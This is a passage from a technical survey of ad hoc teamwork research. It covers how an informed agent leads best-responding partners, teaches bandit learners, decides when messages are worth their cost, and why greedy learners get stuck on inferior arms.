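The program can stop early because the route that loses the least reward never needs to repeat an action. If the leader played a1 twice, the partner would respond with b1 both times, so the leader could skip the rounds in between. If the partner played b1 twice after the opening round, the leader could play its later action the first time. The number of rounds before the team settles on the best pair, counting the opening one, is therefore at most the number of actions available to the agent with fewer. Stone and colleagues prove that this limit can't be lowered in general by constructing payoff tables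 of every size in which every shortcut gives a reward of 0. If each agent has d actions, the computation grows as d³.

Detours are common in larger games. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random tables of each size, with the best pair worth 100 and every other pair worth between 0 and 100. A detour beat the direct jump from at least one starting pair in only 44 of the 3×3 tables, compared with 928 of the 10×10 tables. In the 10×10 tables, the route that lost the least payoff never took more than five rounds.

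### Changing expectations instead of beliefs about payoffs

A bandit learner is wrong about its arms' payoffs, and the teacher corrects it by producing more payoffs for it to observe. In the model where the informed agent leads its partner, the partner must already know the payoffs to work out a best response, and it is wrong only about what the leader will do.

This makes leading more predictable than teaching a bandit learner, where a demonstration can backfire. A leader's move always has its intended effect, so the leader can plan the whole sequence of moves in advance. The partner also forgets old moves completely, whereas a bandit learner's averages include every payoff it has seen. But the leader has to keep playing a2 to hold the partner at b2, while the bandit teacher can return to Arm∗ as soon as the learner prefers the right arm.

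Even a partner who knows the table doesn't move to b2 by itself. Stone and colleagues suggest that it may not be fully aware of the leader's payoffs, or may not trust the leader to do its part. The second explanation fits the model better, because the partner knows how to respond to a2 once it has seen the leader play it.

### Partners with longer memories

A longer memory can change which route is best. If the partner remembers three moves, one a2 among two a0s doesn't make it leave b0, so the leader earns 0 for two rounds. The direct route now costs 15 + 40 + 40 = 95. The other route needs two rounds of a1 and then three of a2 before the partner reaches b2, which costs 15 + 60 + 21 = 96, so the direct route is now slightly better. (The article gives 106 because it counts the opening round as 25 instead of 15.)

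The partner may also pick the right action because of a memory it is about to lose. In another of the article's tables, a partner who remembers one each of a0, a1 and a2 plays b2, and the team gets the maximum of 100. If the leader then repeats a2, the a0 drops out of the partner's memory and the partner plays something else for a round. The program therefore has to check that the partner will keep playing the right action before it counts a route as finished.

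The argument against repeating actions no longer works either. Stone and colleagues describe a game with a two-move memory in which the leader's best route returns to a0 after leaving it. The partner answers a0 alone with b0 and a2 alone with b2, but it answers an even mixture of the two with b3, which is a useful step towards the best pair. This example disproved their earlier conjecture about the longest route a leader could need, and they leave the exact limit as an open problem.

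The program's state has to include the partner's whole memory, so a game with x leader actions, y partner actions and a memory of k moves has xᵏy states. In 30 seconds on a 1 GHz laptop, the program could solve games up to 60×60 when the partner remembered one move, but only up to 9×9 with three moves and 4×4 with five.

Stone and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof uses the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit every node exactly once. They turn any network of n nodes into a leading game:

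- Each of the leader's main actions stands for visiting a particular node at a particular step, and the partner's best response is normally to copy the leader's last move.
- Moving between nodes that aren't connected brings a huge loss.
- For each node there is a "trap" action that pays the partner's side slightly less than copying after one visit. If the partner remembers two visits to the same node, the trap looks better than copying, and the partner stays in it long enough to ruin the route.
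- A final pair of actions pays far more than anything else, but the partner won't play its half until it has forgotten the start of the game.

The leader can reach the final pair below a certain cost only if the network has a Hamiltonian path. But the partner needs a memory of n moves to detect every repeated visit, so the proof shows that leading is hard when memory can grow with the game. For a partner with a fixed memory of two or three moves, xᵏy grows only polynomially with the number of actions, so the difficulty is practical, as the laptop timings show.

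### Partners who sometimes move at random

Suppose the partner chooses at random with probability ε and plays its best response otherwise. The random moves don't disrupt the leader's plan, because the partner's next best response depends only on what the leader did. The program replaces each payoff in the table with its expected value, which is (1 − ε) times the payoff plus ε times the average of its row.

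Randomness can still change the best route. In the 3×3 game, row a1 averages 16.7 across the partner's actions and row a2 averages 24.3, so playing a1 first becomes less attractive as the partner acts randomly more often. Once ε exceeds 9/32, or about 0.28, jumping directly to a2 has the lower expected loss.

The partner's randomness can also change the best destination. Suppose one row yields 100 or 0, depending on the partner's action, and another always yields 80. When the partner is trying to match the first row, that row is worth 100(1 − ε/2) on average, which is less than 80 if ε is above 0.4. A leader with an erratic partner therefore needs a row with good rewards throughout more than a single good cell. If the partner acts completely at random, the leader cannot influence it and should go straight to the row with the highest average.

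### An earlier teacher, and learners who respond to rewards

Brafman and Tennenholtz's 1996 precursor, *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, uses a learner that tries actions and learns from the rewards, without computing best responses. They call their teacher "embedded" because it can influence the learner only by acting in the same environment. Their use of the word is looser than Stone and Kraus's.

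Each agent has two actions, and the teacher wants the learner to choose action 1. If action 1 gives the learner a higher payoff whatever the teacher does, there is little to teach. If it gives a higher payoff against only one of the teacher's actions, the teacher can keep playing that action. If even the worst payoff from action 2 beats the best from action 1, teaching cannot work. The remaining games have the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. The learner always gets more in the current round by defecting (action 2), but it does better when both agents cooperate (action 1) than when both defect. No constant action by the teacher can make cooperation look better to the learner, so the teacher has to respond to what the learner does.

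Brafman and Tennenholtz show that if the teacher knows the learner's internal state, finding the teacher's best policy is a standard planning problem, a Markov decision process. They tested two kinds of learner. A "blind" Q-learner keeps one running value for each action and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new reward. An ordinary Q-learner also remembers the last pair of actions and takes future rewards into account. Both choose actions partly at random, and a temperature setting controls how random the choices are.

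For the blind learner, an approximately optimal teaching policy brought cooperation close to 100% at low temperatures, while two blind learners playing each other reached about 80%. Computing the policy took 12 hours for about 40,000 states. The ordinary learner would have needed about 10¹⁸ states, so the teacher played tit-for-tat instead, copying the learner's previous move. Tit-for-tat worked poorly on the blind learner, which can't connect a defection with the punishment a round later. With the ordinary learner, it produced almost 100% cooperation at temperatures above 3, but it did worse when the learner explored little. When the temperature fell over time, a second Q-learner appeared to be a more effective teacher.

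Their one case of costly teaching involves two agents pushing a block for 10,000 rounds. Each can push hard or gently, and the designer wants the block to go as far as possible. The learner's own payoffs are:

| | Teacher pushes hard | Teacher pushes gently |
|---|---|---|
| Learner pushes hard | 3 | 2 |
| Learner pushes gently | 6 | 1 |

A teacher that always pushes gently trains the learner to push hard, but limits the team to 10,000 of a possible 20,000 hard pushes. Brafman and Tennenholtz instead had the teacher push gently for K rounds and hard afterward. With a good choice of K, this did much better than constant gentle pushing. Two learners without a teacher managed only 7,618 hard pushes. Brafman and Tennenholtz found the best K by simulation, and the result changed sharply around that value.

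The teacher gives up hard pushes early to gain more later, as a bandit teacher gives up pulls of Arm∗. What the learner has learned stops being true once the teacher starts pushing hard, because the learner would then earn 6 by easing off and only 3 by continuing. The strategy presumably works because the learner changes its values very slowly, by a thousandth of the difference at each step. The agents have separate payoffs, so the experiment is more about getting work out of a learner than helping a teammate with the same goal.

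### Several teammates, and teammates of unknown type

With one partner, the leader can always reach the best pair of actions by playing its own part and waiting for the partner to respond. In *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates*, Agmon and Stone (2012) found that this does not always work with two partners, because they also respond to each other. In their example, the best combination gives a reward of 20, but each partner's best response to the other is to keep its current action, whatever the leader does, so the leader can secure at most 8. Their method is for the leader to find the best cycle of joint actions it can reach, then the way there that loses the least reward.

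*Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams* (Agmon, Barrett and Stone, 2014) adds a teammate who might be either a best responder or another informed leader. Two informed agents could in principle reason forever about what each thinks the other thinks, but Agmon and colleagues prove that, with only two agents, the useful depth of this reasoning grows at most linearly with the number of actions. In their 4×4 example, deeper reasoning shortens the route from three moves to two and then to one, the minimum.

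A cautious leader might treat every unknown teammate as a simple best responder and adjust if it turns out to be cleverer. With one or two teammates, the best outcome stays reachable after such a mistake. With three, the first move can be irreversible. In the paper's example, the leader should open with a0 if the unknown teammate is informed and with a1 if it is a best responder. The right opening leads to a payoff of 20 per round, and Agmon and colleagues value the wrong one at 3.5, because the other two teammates then lock into a poor cycle. (The route they print to illustrate excessive caution actually follows from the opposite mistake, treating a best responder as informed.)

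The REACT algorithm identifies these points of no return and weights the long-run payoffs by the probability of each teammate type. If the teammate is informed with probability 0.8, opening with a0 is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 16.7 per round, and opening with a1 is worth 6.8. REACT considers the payoff lost along the way only when the long-run values are equal.

Agmon and colleagues tested REACT on 10 million random games with four agents and three actions each. One teammate could be any of four types, and REACT assigned equal probability to each. The table gives the number of games in which the team missed its best cycle. The ranges cover the three possible wrong guesses about the teammate's type.

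| Teammate's true type | Leader guesses wrongly | Leader uses REACT |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 88 to 461 | 88 |
| Best responder | 27,618 to 39,097 | 9,709 |
| Best responder that never uses one of its actions | 54,072 to 73,932 | 16,829 |
| Always picks the second-best response | 4,408 to 5,065 | 3,059 |

Even the worst guess mattered in fewer than 1% of games, since a leader in a random game can usually steer the team almost anywhere. Agmon and colleagues warn that wrong guesses may do more harm in real tasks. The results also give little support to their main warning, against assuming that a teammate is naive. Mistaking an informed teammate for a best responder spoiled 88 games, the same number as REACT, while mistaking a best responder for an informed teammate spoiled 27,618. Only an informed teammate can help the team recover from the leader's mistake.

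## What if the teacher can send messages but does not know how its teammates choose?

In the models so far, an informed agent could influence a teammate only through its own actions. Barrett and colleagues added messages in their 2014 bandit model, where the teacher joins an existing team and may not know what rule its teammates follow. In their example, robots carrying supplies after a disaster choose among a few routes that differ in speed and safety. A robot that knows the routes well could tell the others about them, but messages take time to send, and the others understand only certain kinds.

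### Two arms and three kinds of message

The team has n members besides the teacher. There are two arms, each paying 1 or 0, and every agent can pull both, so the teacher has no better arm of its own. Each of the R rounds starts with a communication phase, in which every agent can broadcast one message of each kind:

- An observation gives the arm that the sender last pulled and what it paid.
- A mean gives the sender's average for one arm and the number of pulls behind it.
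- A suggestion names an arm for the teammates to pull.

All the agents then choose an arm at the same time. Each message carries a penalty, and the team wants the largest total payoff after subtracting these penalties.

Every agent understands the messages from the start, but the teacher can't control how its teammates respond to them. The survey by Mirsky and colleagues distinguishes known communication protocols like this one from protocols that an agent has to learn during the task.

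In the original bandit, the learner saw every payoff. Here the teacher sees its teammates' payoffs, but the teammates learn about the teacher's payoffs only from its messages. To teach, the teacher must therefore pull an arm and send a message about the result. It can often do this with the better arm, in which case the only loss from teaching is the penalty for sending the message.

For example, suppose one round is left, and the two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5. Seven greedy teammates have had two successes in five pulls of the better arm and six in ten of the worse one, so they are about to pull the worse arm. The teacher has had five successes in six pulls of the better arm, including the latest. If it sends that latest observation, the better arm's record rises only to 3/6, and nobody switches. If it sends its mean, the record rises to 7/11, or about 0.64, and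 all seven teammates switch. The team's expected reward rises by 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, so the message is worth sending if the penalty for sending it is less than that. With one teammate, the gain would be only 0.2.

The teacher can also choose what to report. In the original bandit, a failed demonstration lowered Arm1's average, which sometimes made teaching a mistake. Here the teacher can withhold a failure and send an observation after its next success, and the teammates don't account for what it leaves out. But the teacher can report only payoffs it has collected, so even a teacher that knows the better arm's true success probability can't state it.

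Barrett and colleagues also let the teacher pull the worse arm, Arm2, because the result may be useful in a message. The earlier argument against pulling Arm2 compared the teacher's certain loss with one possible mistake by one learner. That argument is no longer enough to rule it out, because reporting one failure might stop seven teammates from making the same mistake.

### Writing the problem as a Markov decision process

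If the teacher knows how its teammates choose, its problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. The state must contain everything from the past that affects the future. The program for the original bandit solved a small MDP whose state consisted of four counts and the number of rounds left.

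With messages and a larger team, the state has more parts:

| Part of the state | What it contains | Limit on the number of values |
|---|---|---|
| The team's record | The teammates' pulls and successes on each arm | (nR)⁴ |
| The teacher's record | The teacher's pulls and successes on each arm | R⁴ |
| The shared record | The part of the teacher's record that it has reported | R⁴ |
| Round | The current round | R |
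| Phase | Communication or action | 2 |
| Suggestion | The teacher's latest suggestion, if any | 3 |

Multiplying the limits gives at most 6n⁴R¹³ states. The teacher has two options in the action phase and 18 in the communication phase, because it can send an observation or not, send the mean of one arm or neither, and suggest one arm or neither.

The shared record needs its own entry because messages can overlap. If the teacher reports a success and later sends its mean for the same arm, the mean already includes that success. The teammates therefore replace the earlier report with the mean, so that they don't count the success twice.

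The published state seems to leave out which arm the teacher pulled last and what reward it got. The teacher needs both to send an observation, and they can't be worked out from the totals. There are only four possible combinations of arm and reward, so adding them to the state multiplies the limit by at most 4.

The whole team needs only four counts because Barrett and colleagues assume that the teammates are tightly coordinated, meaning they share every payoff and act on the same pooled record. If each teammate acted on its own record, the state would need four counts per teammate, and the number of possible states could grow exponentially with team size. For seven teammates and ten rounds, the upper limit on the number of possible values for the team's part of the state would rise from 24 million to 10²⁸.

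### Four results, from a known team to unknown arms

Barrett and colleagues start with a teacher that knows everything about the team and the arms, then remove some of this knowledge at each step. They argue that in every case the teacher can compute its plan in time that grows polynomially with the number of rounds and teammates.

| What the teacher knows about the team | Success probabilities of the arms | Plan |
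|---|---|---|
| Its exact rule, which may involve chance | Known | Exact |
| That it follows one of a finite set of deterministic rules | Known | Exact |
| That it is ε-greedy or UCB, but not the value of ε or the size of the UCB bonus | Known | Approximate |
| The same | Unknown | Approximate |

**A known team.** This is the MDP described above. Dynamic programming solves it exactly, in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

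The team uses one of two deterministic rules, greedy or UCB. The UCB bonus is the one given earlier for UCB1, but with an adjustable factor c, set to 1 here, in place of √2.

Suppose the team has the record from the earlier comparison of these rules, with one success in two pulls of the first arm and five in eight of the second. A greedy team pulls the second arm next and a UCB team pulls the first, so the teacher can identify the team's rule from that pull.

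Both rules are deterministic, so a single pull that contradicts a rule excludes it. At any point, either both rules are still possible, only greedy is, or only UCB is. These three cases triple the limit to 18n⁴R¹³, and the plan is still exact. With k candidate rules, the limit is multiplied by 2ᵏ − 1, so Barrett and colleagues treat the number of rules as fixed.

The team now follows either an ε-greedy or a UCB rule, and ε or c can be any number between 0 and 1. An ε-greedy team sometimes pulls an arm at random, so the teacher can seldom rule out ε-greedy for certain and has to work with probabilities.

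Not knowing how its teammates choose makes the teacher's problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the whole state. The agent chooses its actions using a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Computing an exact plan is very hard in general. Hsu, Lee and Rong note in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* that it is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is finite, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

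They also explain why an approximate plan can be much easier to find. If two beliefs are close, the best plans from them have similar values, so a planner can use one value for a neighbourhood of beliefs. The difficulty then depends on the covering number, the number of neighbourhoods of a given size needed to cover all the beliefs the agent could reach.

The covering number is much smaller if the agent can observe most of the state. In a test problem called Tag, a robot chases a target that it usually can't see. The problem has 870 states, so a belief is a list of 870 probabilities. But the robot always knows its own position, so only about 29 of those probabilities can be above zero at a time. Hsu and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm found an approximate solution to Tag in less than a minute.

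The bandit teacher is in a similar position. It sees every pull and payoff, and only the team's rule is hidden. Barrett and colleagues show that a few numbers are enough to describe its belief:

- For ε, the teacher counts how often the teammates followed the leading arm and how often they didn't. Each count is at most nR.
- For c, it keeps the lowest and highest values that fit what the team has done.
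- It also keeps the probability that the team is ε-greedy and not UCB.

A UCB team's choice of arm can narrow the range for c. In the earlier record, the first arm has one success in two pulls and the second has five in eight, so their UCB scores are equal when c is about 0.23. If the team pulls the first arm, c must be higher than that, and if it pulls the second, c must be lower.

The teacher can also update its belief about the team's type. Suppose it first gives each type a probability of 0.5, and then one teammate pulls the first arm, which has the lower average. A UCB teammate would do this with probability 0.77, the chance that c is above 0.23. An ε-greedy teammate would do it with probability 0.25, averaging over all values of ε. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability that the team is ε-greedy to about 0.25. If seven teammates all pull the first arm, and ε-greedy teammates make their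 random choices independently, that probability falls to about 0.001.

The number of neighbourhoods needed to cover these beliefs is polynomial in n, R and 1/δ, where δ is the size of a neighbourhood. The teacher can therefore find a plan whose expected total is within any chosen distance η of the best, in time polynomial in n, R and 1/η.

Barrett and colleagues base this on a theorem by Hsu and colleagues, which assumes that the planner is given a suitable set of neighbourhoods in advance. Finding that set can be the hard part. But Hsu and colleagues also prove a theorem that doesn't require it, provided that the covering number of all the reachable beliefs is small. Barrett and colleagues bound the covering number of the whole belief space, so their conclusion doesn't seem to depend on being given the set.

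**Unknown arms.** In the final case, the teacher doesn't know the arms' success probabilities and starts by treating every value as equally likely. It is better informed than its teammates only because it sees their payoffs as well as its own unreported ones. It has to learn about the arms and the team while collecting reward.

This adds surprisingly little computation, because the teacher's belief about an arm depends only on the arm's numbers of pulls and successes, which the state already contains. After five successes in eight pulls, for example, the expected success probability is (5 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. Barrett and colleagues still allow an extra factor of (nR)² for these beliefs. The plan is again approximate, with the same kind of guarantee.

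### Polynomial time can still be too long

For two arms, seven teammates and ten rounds, the limit of 6n⁴R¹³ is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ states. Most of these are impossible, because they have more successes than pulls or totals that don't fit the round. Only about 5 billion could occur if nobody has pulled an arm before the first round. Each state would also take more computation than in the program for the original bandit, because seven teammates can produce up to 120 combinations of pulls and payoffs in a single round.

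A third arm makes a full table unrealistic. The limit becomes 8n⁶R¹⁹, or about 9 × 10²⁴, and the last round alone has about 14 trillion possible states. Longer games are also a problem, even with two arms, because doubling the number of rounds multiplies the limit by 8,192, while doubling the size of the team multiplies it by 16. These figures all apply to a team whose rule the teacher knows.

Barrett and colleagues therefore used POMCP (Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning), a form of the tree search described earlier, in their experiments. POMCP represents the teacher's belief with a sample of guesses about the team. Each guess specifies a type, a value for ε or c, and a probability that the teammates will follow a suggestion. POMCP bases each simulated game on one of these guesses. As the real team acts, POMCP shifts the sample towards guesses that fit the team's actions.

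### Does the planner beat simple rules?

Barrett and colleagues ran 100 trials in each setting, with ten rounds, seven teammates and three arms by default. They drew ε, c and the arms' success probabilities at random between 0 and 1, using the same draws for every method. They divided the team's reward by what it would have earned if every agent had always pulled the best arm.

The experiments compared POMCP with two simple rules. In both, the teacher always pulls the best arm, but in one it sends nothing and in the other it reports its last observation every round. Sending the other messages while pulling the best arm generally did worse.

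Message costs varied between trials, from 0 to 3m for a mean, 0 to 2m for an observation, and 0 to m for a suggestion, where m was 0.75 by default. At that setting, the average cost of sending a mean was 1.125, which is more than the maximum reward from a single pull.

POMCP did significantly better than both simple rules, with ε-greedy teams and with UCB teams. Its reward fell as the penalty per message rose, and it stopped sending messages when the penalty was too high. At high penalties, the silent teacher is the harder rule to beat, because the other rule incurs the penalty for an observation every round whether or not it helps.

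The results were similar when the planner knew the team's true behaviour from the start. Not knowing the rule therefore seems to matter little here, perhaps because seven teammates who act on the same record quickly reveal how they choose.

### Teams written by students

The planner had an advantage in those tests because the teams followed the kinds of rule it was considering. Barrett and colleagues therefore also tested it with teams that undergraduate and graduate students had written for an assignment. The students designed whole teams without thinking about outsiders joining them. Their agents used the same three messages but didn't always share their results, so the assumption of tight coordination no longer held. The planner still treated them as coordinated ε-greedy or UCB teams. In a 2014 talk, Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that their theoretical guarantees don't apply to the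 student teams.

At first, the choice of method made little difference, because the student teams quickly found the best arm themselves. Barrett and colleagues then made the problem harder by lowering the chance of success whenever a teammate pulled the best arm in the first five rounds. Neither the teammates nor the teacher knew about this, but the teacher still knew the arm's true value. They tested how the results changed with four parameters:

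| Parameter | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Message price (m) | 0.08 to 2.56 | Staying silent came closer to the best behaviour as messages became more expensive |
| Rounds | 10 to 50 | Communication helped more in longer games, which gave the team more time to use the information |
| Arms | 2 to 10 | Communication helped less with more arms, because it was harder to get teammates to choose the best one |
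| Teammates | 1 to 9 | Other agents' messages were more likely to outweigh the teacher's, but the team gained more if the teacher convinced it |

Sending an observation every round became more effective as the team grew. This fits the earlier example, where a message to seven teammates was worth seven times as much as a message to one.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that planning what to communicate helps even when the teacher's model of its teammates is wrong. The evidence is strongest for teams that were unlucky early on. In the default game, the artificial bad luck lasted five of the ten rounds, and without it the informed teacher's messages made little difference.

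Another test used a teacher that didn't know the arms' payoffs. The simple rules now chose arms ε-greedily, with ε = 0.1, and an added comparison had the teacher act like any other team member. POMCP again did better by communicating, with the ε-greedy and UCB teams and with the students' teams. However, communication costs were very low in this test. With m set at 0.04, the cost of sending even a mean was at most 0.12.

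Barrett's thesis, *Making friends on the fly*, places this kind of planning in a wider algorithm called PLASTIC. When the agent meets a new team, PLASTIC works out which of the agent's earlier teammates the new ones most resemble, then uses what it learned from those earlier teammates. This is useful if the designer can't list a few likely rules in advance.

None of the three messages lets the teacher ask a question, so it can learn about the team only from its members' actions and messages. *Adapting Plans Through Communication with Unknown Teammates* proposes that an agent use messages to reduce its own uncertainty about what a teammate will do.

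### When sending a message costs a pull

Sending a message can also use up the sender's turn. In *Coordinated Versus Decentralized Exploration In Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Chakraborty, Chua and colleagues (2017) studied teams in which each agent either pulls an arm or broadcasts the result of its previous pull. No agent starts with better information about the arms, and all run the same program, so the team isn't ad hoc in the usual sense. But the choice between acting and informing is close to the original teacher's dilemma.

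Payoffs are normally distributed with a known standard deviation. If several agents pull the same arm in a round, they all receive the same payoff, so only one of them needs to report it.

After each pull, an agent estimates how the team would do if it broadcast the result next and how it would do if it pulled an arm instead. Let M be the number of agents, L the number of rounds left, v the expected payoff of one pull, and g the amount by which the broadcast would raise the average payoff of later pulls. The published formulas simplify to this condition for considering a broadcast:

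(L − 1)Mg > v.

The right-hand side is the payoff the agent gives up. The left-hand side is the improvement multiplied by all the pulls that could benefit. With 1,000 agents, 400 rounds left and an expected payoff of 0.5, an improvement of just over a millionth per pull is enough.

The agent calculates g from optimistic estimates. If its latest payoff was above the publicly known average for the arm it pulled, it assumes that this arm is as good as the evidence reasonably allows and that the others are as bad as the evidence reasonably allows. Otherwise, it assumes the reverse.

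If everyone followed this condition alone, hundreds of agents might give up a pull to report the same payoff. Each agent therefore estimates how many others pulled its arm and broadcasts with probability roughly one divided by that number. On average, about one agent reports each arm.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared the team with a central controller that sees the payoff of every arm in every round at no cost. The controller assigns more agents to arms with higher averages and becomes more selective over time. They prove that the controller's average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds T grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor.

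They have no such proof for the team without a controller, so they tested it by simulation. Each simulation had 25 agents per arm, and the arms' expected payoffs were evenly spaced from 1 down to 0.05. In 500-round games with 10 to 100 arms, agents that broadcast had much lower regret than agents that learned alone. One of the two methods for learning alone was easy to beat because it was still in its initial exploration phase after 500 rounds.

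They also tested agents that skipped the value calculation and only limited duplicate reports. With 40 arms, these agents did slightly better than those using the full rule in games of about 100 rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the full rule produced too few broadcasts for such a short game. The full rule did better in longer games and matched the central controller from about 10,000 rounds.

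Broadcasting looks especially attractive here because the teams are large. With 40 arms there were 1,000 agents, so one broadcast gave up a thousandth of the team's pulls for that round. By contrast, the robot on the beaches gives up its whole turn to influence one teammate.

A team can communicate much less if one designer writes the program for all its members. *Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Limited Communication* (Agarwal, Aggarwal and Azizzadenesheli, 2021) gives a method in which each agent broadcasts the best arm it knows, and proves a limit on each agent's regret. The time between broadcasts keeps doubling, so a million pulls require only about 20 broadcasts.

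More recent work on when information is worth exchanging also tends to assume a shared protocol. In *Pay to Learn, Share to Earn* (2026), bandit players earn rewards for sending their observations to a central server and pay to receive the combined results. Their behaviour moves between full collaboration and learning alone as the price of receiving information changes. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026) uses a rule that sends a message only if its value to the team outweighs the resources needed to deliver it. *The Collaboration Gap* tests language models with unfamiliar partners and no agreed protocol, but it measures whether they can collaborate at all, not when a message is worth sending.

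## How does the value of teaching depend on how the learner learns?

Most results on when to teach assume a greedy learner, whose mistakes can be permanent. A learner that explores finds some of its mistakes without help, so it may need fewer demonstrations. A learner that knows the teacher is informed can learn more from each demonstration.

### How a greedy learner gets stuck

If the learner tries each of its arms once under the earlier success probabilities of p∗ = 0.5, p1 = 0.4 and p2 = 0.16, Arm1 fails and Arm2 succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. After that outcome, the learner never returns to Arm1 unaided, because one success keeps Arm2's average above Arm1's average of 0. Each of its remaining pulls then has an expected reward of 0.16 instead of 0.4.

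This isn't the only way for the learner to end up on the wrong arm:

| First results | Probability | What the learner does next |
|---|---|---|
| Arm1 succeeds, Arm2 fails | 0.336 | Stays with Arm1 for good |
| Arm1 fails, Arm2 succeeds | 0.096 | Stays with Arm2 for good |
| Both fail | 0.504 | Stays with whichever arm succeeds first |
| Both succeed | 0.064 | May end up on either arm |

If both arms fail and the learner breaks ties at random, Arm2 is the first to succeed with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.4) = 2/7. This adds 0.504 × 2/7 = 0.144 to the probability of getting stuck, so in a long game the learner gets stuck in one of these two ways with probability 0.24. If the learner always chose Arm2 in a tie, as it usually does in the published program, this probability would be 0.6, because the learner would never return to Arm1 after a failed first pull.

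Now suppose that the learner is stuck and Arm2 has since failed twice. Arm1 has no successes in one pull and Arm2 has one in three. A successful demonstration would raise Arm1's average to 1/2, and the learner would switch. With one round left, the teacher should still exploit, as in the earlier example with these probabilities, but not with two or three. The totals for a learner that breaks ties at random are:

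| Rounds left | Demonstrate now | Exploit now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 1.383 | 1.320 |
| 3 | 2.149 | 2.058 |

In the earlier example, under the same tie rule, the teacher should exploit when two or three rounds are left, because a failed demonstration could delay the learner's own return to Arm1. That risk doesn't arise with a stuck learner, which would not return to Arm1 on its own.

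A demonstration can also help a stuck learner without changing its next pull. Right after the first two pulls, Arm2's average is 1, so a success from Arm1 brings Arm1's average only to 1/2, which is still lower. But two failures in a row from Arm2, which have a probability of 0.71, would now make the learner switch, whereas before the demonstration no number of failures would have.

### When greedy choice fails in general

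The learner can also abandon a good arm even after it has succeeded. If Arm1 has succeeded once in seven pulls, its average is about 0.14, while Arm2's average tends towards 0.16 and may never fall below Arm1's again.

In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) used this idea to prove the first general results on the failure of greedy choice. They consider a series of customers who each read all earlier reviews, choose one of two products, and leave a review. If every customer chooses the product with the higher average rating, their choices match those of a single greedy player.

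Before the first customer arrives, each product already has N reviews, each positive or negative. The simplest way for customers to get stuck is for all N reviews of the better product to be negative. If each of those reviews has a 0.4 probability of being positive, the probability of this is 0.6 when N is 1 but only about 0.00004 when N is 20. More initial reviews therefore make this failure much less likely, though they may not solve the whole problem.

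The proof instead combines two less extreme events. The better product's average after the N initial reviews is below some threshold, and the worse product's average never falls below a slightly higher threshold. If both happen, no customer ever chooses the better product. The events are independent because each depends only on its own product's reviews. To make this precise, Banihashem and colleagues write out each product's future reviews in advance, as Stone and colleagues do when they put payoffs in fixed queues.

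When the two products' success probabilities differ by at most about 1/√N, the probability of getting stuck is at least a constant times 1/√N, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant. Quadrupling the number of initial reviews therefore only halves this lower bound. For a wider gap Δ, the bound falls exponentially with NΔ². The theorem also requires both success probabilities to stay some margin away from 0 and 1, and N to be large enough for that margin. A separate theorem covers small N.

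The guarantee is strongest when a wrong choice loses little, which fits the practical defence of the old robot's greedy rule. In that case, a demonstration would also gain little per trip.

Being slightly optimistic doesn't solve the problem, and pessimism doesn't help at all. In Banihashem and colleagues' model, each customer can adjust an average based on n reviews by up to √(η/n) in either direction. For any constant η, the probability of getting stuck is at least e^(−O(η)), so the expected loss still grows in proportion to the number of customers. UCB1 avoids this because its bonus corresponds to an η that grows with the logarithm of the number of pulls.

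However, if even a small share of customers are sufficiently optimistic, they choose the better product often enough for the others to learn its value. A teacher that demonstrates Arm1 provides the same kind of evidence, but can do so with far fewer pulls because it already knows which arm needs testing.

Using Bayes' rule instead of plain averages doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose that the players' beliefs are accurate on average and put arm A ahead of arm B by 0.1 in expected payoff. Every player chooses whichever arm currently looks better. Banihashem and colleagues prove that with probability at least 0.1 they never try B. The proof is short:

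1. A's estimated lead starts at 0.1. New evidence can move it up or down, but the average change is zero.
2. The players try B only when the estimated lead has fallen to 0 or below.
3. If they were certain to try B eventually, the average lead at that moment would be 0 or below, which contradicts step 1.
4. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the lead is never above 1. To keep its average at 0.1, there must be at least a 0.1 chance that the players never try B.

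### When a greedy learner can correct itself

A greedy learner can do better if it can learn about one arm from the other's payoffs. For example, suppose it knows its arms' success probabilities add up to 56%. After enough pulls of Arm2, it learns that Arm2 succeeds about 16% of the time. It can then work out, without pulling Arm1 again, that Arm1 succeeds about 40% of the time.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when this kind of knowledge is enough. The learner has a finite list of possible worlds, each assigning an expected payoff to every arm. It uses least squares to find the world that best fits its data, then pulls the arm with the highest expected payoff in that world. The payoffs have normally distributed noise.

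The problem is "self-identifiable" if, for every inferior arm, knowing its true expected payoff is enough to prove that it is inferior. In the example, a learner that knows Arm2's probability is 0.16 can rule out every world in which Arm2 is best. By the theorem, greedy choice succeeds when the problem is self-identifiable, meaning that its regret grows only logarithmically.

Otherwise there is a "decoy", a false world in which an inferior arm has the same expected payoff as in the real world but is the best arm. If the learner didn't know the sum of the two probabilities, one decoy would be a world in which Arm2 succeeds 16% of the time and Arm1 only 5%. The learner can't distinguish that world from the real one by pulling Arm2 more. Slivkins and colleagues prove that after one initial payoff from each arm, the greedy learner has a positive probability of pulling the decoy arm forever. That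 probability may be very small, but expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy choice fails in most standard bandit problems with structured payoffs, including almost all cases where expected payoffs are a linear function of an arm's known features. It can do well if the circumstances of each choice vary enough and payoffs depend on those circumstances in a simple way, because the variation then leads the learner to try different arms without meaning to explore.

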